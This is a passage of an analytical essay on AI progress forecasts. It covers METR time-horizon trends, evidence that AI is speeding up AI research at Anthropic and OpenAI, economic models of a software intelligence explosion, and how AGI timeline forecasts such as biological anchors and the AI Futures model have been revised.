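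The time a task takes humans may also be a poor guide to its difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

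The trend since 2023 starts with GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, so it includes some of this easy progress. The more recent growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't depend on it, because both models lie above the flat stretch. The horizon rose twelvefold between them in about a year, doubling every 3.3 months. Even at the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, the doubling time would be about five months, still shorter than seven months.

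Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or that some model was a big leap, require a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree is on a thermometer. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI ability and that every available measure can distort it. Measuring in hours doesn't solve the problem. An hour is always the same amount of human time, but nobody has shown that going from one hour to two takes the same gain in ability as going from 100 to 200.

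This is a good reason not to read the chart as a graph of intelligence. It is a weaker objection to using the chart to predict what length of software task models will manage by a given date. Such a prediction can be right or wrong whatever the underlying ability looks like, and so far the main error has been to predict lengths that were too short.

### A year of work by 2028?

If a working year is 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow 167-fold from 12 hours to reach it, which takes about 7.4 doublings (log₂(167) ≈ 7.4). Starting from February 2026, that would take 27 months at 3.6 months per doubling, ending in spring 2028, or until mid-2030 at seven months per doubling. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the interval for Opus 4.6.

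| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings needed | If doubling takes 3.6 months | If doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 8.6 | Late summer 2028 | Early 2031 |
| 12 hours | 7.4 | Spring 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 66 hours | 4.9 | Summer 2027 | End of 2028 |

Starting from a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was already out, the faster trend gives late spring 2028, so the newer measurement hardly changes the answer. In March 2025, the original paper by Kwa and colleagues projected much slower growth, with a horizon of one working month (167 hours) arriving between late 2028 and early 2031. On the faster trend, it would arrive in spring 2027.

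Even if the trend holds, a work-year of benchmark tasks may not equal a year of an experienced employee's work. METR's timings come from people who are new to the project, and METR suggests treating a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. On a small set of real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A task that would take an outsider 2,000 hours might therefore take an insider 110 to 400 hours, or about three to ten weeks.

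The horizon is also measured at a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept. At 80%, it is about one-fifth as long. The figures are for software and similar work. METR found horizons in other fields growing at similar rates but from different levels, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Fast exponential growth quickly makes up for even large discounts like these. At 3.6 months per doubling, a fivefold discount delays the date by about eight months and an eighteenfold discount by about fifteen. If models were a hundred times worse in some field but improved at the same rate, they would be about two years behind there.

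Cotra gives a reason to expect the last doublings in task length to be easier than the earlier ones. An hour of debugging is hard to divide among several people because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project splits more easily, and a project that takes years is nearly always a collection of shorter ones. If large projects always split well enough, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could take on software projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the work. Cotra doubts this will fully work, since dividing up a six-month project for people who don't know the larger plan might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and can keep at tedious work, so they can write far more documentation than a human team would. They have also already completed very precisely specified jobs, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks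 or months.

### Do the gains carry over to real work?

A constant discount for the gap between test results and real work only postpones the forecast date. If AI improves more slowly at real work than on tests, the gap will widen and the extrapolation's error will grow each year.

METR's early evidence suggested that AI models were improving about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as novelty or the need to coordinate with others in real time. Each additional feature cut the success rate by roughly 8% beyond what the task's length would predict. But on tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier group. Even the messier group was tidy compared with most jobs. The average task had about three of the features and none had more than eight,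 while writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

Newer data from inside AI companies suggest that models do much worse on real work than on METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their models perform on their own employees' work. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon is about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to estimate the same models' horizons on METR's tests. These estimates are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June.

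Naam's estimates are plausible, though they are not METR measurements. Thirty-three times 16 minutes is just under nine hours, about the 80% horizon one would expect from a model that completes week-long tasks half the time. The real-work figures are harder to interpret. One objection Naam lists is that some of the tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of all requests failed for reasons unrelated to the model, its measured 80% horizon would be close to zero however able it was. Employees may also give harder problems to better models, which would hold the horizon down even as the models improved. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. It has published much less data of this kind, and METR's November report on AI progress at Anthropic was heavily redacted.

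These problems could explain much of a thirtyfold gap, but probably not all of it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks its staff assign than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

The way developers train models suggests why. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer at once. It is much harder to apply to a decision such as which research project to start, because the result may take months to appear and people may disagree whether it was a success. Epoch AI likewise notes that the acceleration it found since 2024 may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

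METR tested this kind of judgement in its November update by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated the newest systems, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the lack of useful designs, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful.

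So judgement is improving, but there are too few such tasks to give a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish, Newsroom America reports. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied the limits of AI evaluation, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that the models fell short on them. In the 2025 study, contractors who read the models' attempts had already found that the models struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to look for information they hadn't been given.

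### Are some abilities missing altogether?

Demis Hassabis lists continual learning and long-term planning among the abilities AGI still needs, and others add memory. Continual learning means learning from experience after training ends. Training normally stops before a model is released, and whatever the model works out during one task is lost by the next unless it or someone else writes it down. An employee, by contrast, is usually more useful after six months than on the first day. If these abilities require new inventions, a chart of past progress can't show when they will arrive.

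METR's tests can't settle the question because they are designed to be self-contained, so neither the person nor the model brings any experience of the project. METR's maintainers had an advantage over its contractors, which suggests how valuable that experience can be. A model could reach a very long time horizon on these tests without acquiring it.

Results from late 2026 count against the stronger versions of the argument. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts an AI system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal as it plays. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, and leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a setup adapted for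 OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, so some of the gain came from the software around the model, but even the lower score is far above what leading models achieved in March.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, or 440 working years. A system that can do this can probably carry out a long plan. It is less clear whether the system chose the plan itself. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. In October, OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing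 conjecture, which had been open since 1991.

Both examples come from areas with unusually clear feedback. A computer can check a proof, and a game shows whether a move worked. The games are also short, so a system can do well on them without remembering anything the following week. The examples show that models can learn within a task and divide up a huge project, which makes it much harder to argue that AI can't plan or adapt at all. But neither shows a model getting better at one job over months.

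An AI may not need to learn as people do. Dwarkesh Patel's point about company message histories applies here, since an AI could pick up from them much of what an employee learns slowly. That would work best in a software firm, where most decisions are written down. It would work less well where people never write down what they know. An AI would then have to learn it on the job, and of all the abilities, this one still has the least evidence.

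## Is AI speeding up AI research, and could that run away?

AI companies write down much of what they decide, and they can test a lot of their work by running it. So AI may become useful in AI research well before it can learn a nurse's or a site manager's job. Better models would then help researchers build better ones, and progress would come sooner than past trends suggest. There is now fairly good evidence that this has begun. But progress may not keep getting faster, because AI could double the pace of research and then speed it up no further.

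### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

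METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. As evidence, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

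Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their forecasts in response, and their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* converts METR's guess into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Raising the twofold speed-up to the power of 0.8 gives the same answer (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The same method would turn METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3 into 1.2 and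 2.4.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

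Reasoning training could instead explain the faster progress, without AI having sped up research. Scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread opened in 2024) points out that this speedup came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's trend steepened by a similar factor only in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. Consistent with this, one of Epoch AI's measures showed no acceleration in 2024. That test allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

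METR's view of late 2025 is compatible with this explanation. But OpenAI's trend stayed roughly straight after its jump, so the late arrival of reasoning training can't easily explain a trend that keeps steepening. Nostalgebraist's account will look better if Anthropic's pace stays at about double through 2027 while its models keep improving, and METR's will look better if the pace keeps rising.

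There are too few models so far to tell whether the trend has become steeper or jumped once. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the points also fit a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR argues against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller speed-up would still lower the estimate of the current pace.

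### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a speed-up from AI that was significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unpublished version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks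 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic then told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted assessment, thought Anthropic already had. On 10 November, Anthropic amended its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

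The announcement therefore adds little to METR's measurement, because the policy lets the company treat the threshold as crossed based on an expectation. The data also can't settle whether the August figure was above or below two, since the interval around METR's main estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. Before a model learns to follow instructions or reason at length, its developer pretrains it to predict the next piece of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has never seen. Researchers often convert the loss into its exponential, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing between. At a perplexity of 2, the model is as uncertain as someone predicting a coin toss.

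In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released loss figures for 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from its own codebase. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that developers should compare models by perplexity, which is calculated from loss, and base shared safety standards on it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss figures use natural logarithms, perplexity had been falling by 2% a year and is now falling by 14%. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the amount of computation in training, would suggest a slowdown.

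The timing of the bend in METR's chart may have an ordinary explanation. gw notes in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its next big model appeared around March 2026, close to the bend, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman described it as two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI could then have scaled up quickly using computing power it already had. On this account, people did most of the research at an ordinary pace and the results were late. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to be more convincing.

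A sevenfold faster fall in loss also doesn't mean that models are improving seven times as fast. Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The years before 2026 look slow on OpenAI's chart partly because much of the progress came from reinforcement learning, and that low starting rate makes the new rate look more dramatic.

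General capability indices do not show the same break. In December, METR hypothesized that this is because models differ in how well they use long outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The loss record is good evidence that pretraining has started to improve quickly again, but weak evidence about why. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of discoveries in training methods as early as 2027.

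### How much faster do people work?

A more controlled way to measure the effect is to compare people working with and without AI. In METR's first trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The trial is still widely quoted as evidence that AI doesn't help, but the developers were using tools from February to June 2025, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

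METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task in advance, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

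METR thinks the real gains were bigger than the trial measured, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to stay out of it. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial no longer gives reliable results.

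METR's next study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave everyone the same task and randomly assigned them to use Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing model further training. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

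That gain comes from replacing one strong model with a better one, so the gain over working without AI is presumably larger. But this was a pilot with a single task, and the task suited AI unusually well because a computer can time a script and nobody had to decide which problem was worth working on.

Surveys give similar figures. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median answers were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. Looking back, the same people estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's first trial had shown how unreliable such self-reports can be.

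Gains in speed and gains in value differ because people change which tasks they do. METR distinguishes the speedup on the tasks people used to do, the speedup on the tasks they do now, and the increase in value. Suppose AI lets a researcher make charts ten times faster than by hand, and the researcher starts making charts that nobody would have bothered with before. Those extra charts may be worth very little, despite the tenfold speedup.

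Counts of code have the same weakness. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, METR's Thomas Kwa argues that if the code is as good and as concise as before, every standard model implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' total output, though he adds that others at METR disagree (Kwa 2026). One possibility raised in discussion of the note is that when code is easier to produce, a team can test many more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

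### From faster workers to faster progress

AI speeds up overall research progress by less than it speeds up individual tasks, partly because it helps with only some of a researcher's work. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the other half still takes as long, so the researcher can at most double their output.

The limit is less strict if extra work on one task can partly make up for less of another. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for it. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, then even with unlimited AI labour research output can rise by a factor of at most

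(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task makes up for another. When σ is 0, every task is indispensable, and automating half of them can at most double output. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about 5.9 times. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be 10 times with σ at 0 and about 370 times with σ at 0.61. Automating the last few tasks therefore raises the limit far more than automating the first few.

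Doubling research effort doesn't double the rate of discovery, because people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. Economists call this stepping on toes. They usually assume that the rate of progress is proportional to research effort raised to a power λ of at most 1. If λ were 0.7, doubling the effort would raise the rate of progress by only 62%.

Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, such as removing duplicated text from training data. A twofold or threefold gain in individual researchers' speed is therefore compatible with METR's estimate that AI has sped up progress by about 1.7 times.

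### When feedback runs away

Suppose AI can do all the work of AI research and the number of chips stays fixed. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *S* lets the same chips do twice as much research. Let *E* be the total research effort that has gone into AI software so far. The returns to software research, *r*, are the number of times *S* doubles each time *E* doubles, so *S* is proportional to *E*^*r*.

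If AI researchers do not get in one another's way, the effort added each month is proportional to *S*. Then:

- growth rate of *S* = *r* × growth rate of *E*
- growth rate of *E* ∝ *S* / *E*
- *E* ∝ *S*^(1/*r*), so growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*^(1 − 1/*r*)

If *r* is above 1, that exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If *r* is below 1, the exponent is negative and growth slows down, because each improvement adds less research capacity than the next one needs.

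When *r* is 1.5, the exponent is one third. Each doubling of *S* raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 1.26, so the next doubling takes 79% as long. Even an infinite number of doublings would take just under 4.9 times as long as the first (1 ÷ (1 − 0.794)). When *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) | All doublings |
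|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 27 years | No end |
| 1 | The same | 5 years | No end |
| 1.07 | 0.96 times | 4.1 years | 11 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 2.2 years | 2.4 years |

Economists call the process a software intelligence explosion when *r* is above 1, but "explosion" describes the shape of the growth curve more than its speed. With an *r* of 1.07, the first few years would be hard to distinguish from ordinary exponential growth.

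We can't tell from METR's measurement which row of the table we are in, because the pace could double once whether *r* is above or below 1, and people still do part of the research. Davidson and Houlden (2025) have modelled the stage when people and AI share the work, with AI's share rising over time.

### Estimates of *r*

Tadepalli tries to estimate from recent data whether AI progress could sustain itself, separating efficiency (how much work AI gets out of a chip) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all). Earlier models treated AI labour as a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak system could replace one brilliant researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

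An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the company has a huge number of AI researchers, but the tasks they can't do hold them up. If AI becomes more capable without becoming more efficient, it can do nearly everything, but the fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates capability returns at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) by combining METR's time-horizon trend with data on how long different tasks take people. The estimate for efficiency returns, which correspond to *r*, is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both estimates are above 1, though the one for efficiency only barely. Tadepalli also simulated the model many times, drawing each input from its range of uncertainty, and an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs.

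That 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about one number, the recent rate of efficiency progress. Existing estimates of it differ by a factor of about ten. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth. AI companies could probably narrow the range a good deal with data they already have.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research. By their calculation, progress becomes self-sustaining if each point raises productivity by at least 15%. Reports from AI engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9% gain compounds to 2.4 times the original productivity, and a 15% gain to 4 times. They call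 this a rough calculation, and see signs that the gain per point has been rising.

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate is less favourable to an explosion than Tadepalli's, but the two don't really conflict. The estimate covers a period when people still did much of the work, while Tadepalli's conditions describe where the feedback is heading if recent trends continue. The feedback could well be too weak for an explosion today but strong enough in two years.

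The software loop also interacts with other feedback loops. In the framework Cunningham and colleagues use, the strengths of separate loops add up, so a loop slightly below the threshold could pass it with help from another. They build on work by Davidson and colleagues (2026), who model AI as one sector of an economy in which innovations in one field help others and higher output pays for more research.

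### Do experiments need more chips?

The discussion so far has considered only the chips needed to run AI researchers. But AI researchers, like human ones, learn mostly from experiments, and these need chips too, since an experiment may mean training a new model. If a laboratory had a million brilliant researchers and no more chips than before, most of them would be waiting for results. Tadepalli explicitly leaves this constraint out of the model, so the 49% figure doesn't account for it.

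How much a fixed supply of chips would limit AI research depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate. Suppose that labour and experimental computing power start out equally important, and that AI multiplies the labour by 1,000 while the chips stay fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, research output only doubles. With an elasticity of 1, it rises 32-fold, and with an elasticity of 2, about 270-fold.

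A shortage of chips also makes a runaway harder to start. In the middle case, research output rises with the square root of *S*, so the growth rate of *S* is proportional to *S*^(1/2 − 1/*r*). Growth then accelerates only if *r* is above 2, instead of 1. Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 is well below 2, though the top of the interval is above it.

One reply is that better software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a model of a given quality, they can run twice as many experiments at that level. If this held for all experiments, the threshold would go back to 1. The gains have been large. Cunningham and colleagues note that the computation needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, halving about every nine months.

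This reply holds as long as small experiments show what will work in large models. Researchers who have to test a method at close to the size of the best current systems benefit less, because that size keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that progress in algorithms has historically depended on continued growth in computing power. Researchers had more chips every year during the period of the 700-fold gain, so it doesn't show how fast they would have improved the software without the additional chips.

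Better researchers might plausibly also need fewer experiments because they would choose them more carefully, which would raise the elasticity of substitution. But choosing experiments takes the kind of research judgment that is still weak in the models METR has tested.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no strong diminishing returns either. This is a good reason to expect the speed-up to continue for a while. It is weaker evidence about a software explosion, in which AI labour would grow a thousandfold while the supply of chips stayed fixed, because no company has been in that position.

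### How short can the loop get?

Even with plenty of chips, each round of AI improvement takes time, because a person or an AI has to think of an improvement, test it, and put the better system to work on the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this time the generation time and shows that it matters more than it does in most models. Progress can grow towards infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If the generation time has a minimum, this can't happen, however much each generation improves on the last.

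In the table's example with *r* at 1.5, the fourth doubling takes three months, the twelfth two weeks and the twenty-fourth less than a day. According to gw, the largest training runs take three to four months. Some improvements, such as more efficient code for running an existing model, don't need a new training run, so the loop can run faster than that. But a laboratory that had to train a new flagship model for every doubling would fall behind this schedule after the first few doublings.

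Ord doesn't conclude that progress would be slow. Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a fixed date. If capability *A* rises at a rate proportional to *A* × log *A*, for example, its growth rate keeps increasing forever, but *A* is finite at every date. Ord also doesn't think that people who use the more explosive models expect anything to become infinite. They expect the curve to fit for a time, and the practical question is how much AI improves before it stops fitting.

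The effect of a feedback loop also depends on which capabilities it improves. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code for AI research, from the broad ones that most of the economy would use. A loop could quickly improve the narrow capabilities without improving the broad ones much. METR's twofold figure is for well-specified tasks, and Naam found that OpenAI's time horizon on its own staff's work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

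AGI could arrive much sooner even without a runaway. If broad abilities kept up and progress stayed at twice its earlier pace, a system that would have taken ten years to build would take five.

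## When do forecasters expect AGI, and how good is their record?

Doubling the pace of progress halves the wait for AGI, but the arrival date still depends on how long the wait would otherwise have been, and forecasters disagree about that by decades. Since 2020 they have changed their methods and moved most of their predicted dates closer.

### Counting computation

The oldest method compares computers with the brain. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the group behind *AI 2027*, traces the idea to the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 he predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted AGI in the late 2020s.

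Ajeya Cotra developed the best-known version, biological anchors, for Open Philanthropy in 2020. A neural network has to be trained before it is any use, and training takes far more computation than running the finished network, so it isn't enough for a computer to match the brain's speed. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains, the method has four main steps:

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does.
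2. Estimate how much computation it would take, with today's methods, to train a neural network that does the same amount.
3. Lower that figure over time as researchers find more efficient algorithms.
4. Work out when somebody could afford the training, given cheaper chips, a larger economy and a growing share of it going to AI.

Cotra's median forecast was about 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, notes that estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude and that modest changes in the biological assumptions can move the date by decades. Also, nobody has shown that a network trained on this scale would be an AGI.

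Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress looks more wrong today than the biological estimates do. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra was close on spending and chip prices but expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Training computation has grown about 3.6-fold a year. With Cotra's rate for algorithms, the combined gain would be 4.7-fold a year, and a millionfold gain would take nine years. With the actual rate, the combined gain is 10.7-fold a year, and a millionfold gain takes less than six years. Sarma and colleagues report that models of this kind give central dates of around 2030 when analysts use the newer figures.

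### Asking researchers

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and published the results in 2024. The median estimate gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance of being able to do every job by 2116.

Those answers are hard to reconcile. A job consists of tasks, so once machines can do all the tasks they should be able to do all the jobs, yet the dates are 69 years apart. People also gave very different answers depending on whether the question named a year and asked for a probability, or the reverse. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the task and job answers, with only moderate confidence. It recommends much more confidently that any summary show how widely individual answers vary.

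The dates also changed a lot in a single year. In the 2022 survey they were 2060 and 2164. AI Futures Project explains all this by saying that most of these researchers have not thought much about forecasting AGI. The survey is good evidence that there was no consensus in 2023, but weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

### Modelling the route through AI research

AI Futures Project thinks test results are now better evidence than comparisons with the brain. Its model starts from METR's time horizons and follows AI through a series of milestones:

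| Milestone | What it means |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI can do all of AI research, with judgement as good as the best human researcher's |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI equals or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work |

In the first stage, the forecasters extend the time-horizon trend until it reaches the length they guess an Automated Coder would need. They then adjust this projection. Growth in chips and staff may slow, which would delay the date. AI help with research and their assumption that each doubling of the horizon eventually gets easier both bring it forward.

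The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher. In this stage the model tracks "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments and learn from them. Once AI does all the coding, the supply of chips for experiments becomes the main limit, and better taste gets more out of each experiment. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. In some simulations it then reaches superintelligence in months, while in others progress stalls until more chips arrive.

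The forecasters run the model many times with different input values. They acknowledge that only some of these values come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. They also adjust the output by hand. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's version gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, which Lifland moved to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. The 10th percentile was 2027 and the 90th was 2085.

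### A year of revisions

Few forecasters have published their changes of mind as regularly as this group.

| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Automated Coder |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Automated Coder |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Automated Coder |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher |

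In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 because of METR's new tests. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That judgement alone removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by roughly six months on a plain exponential trend.

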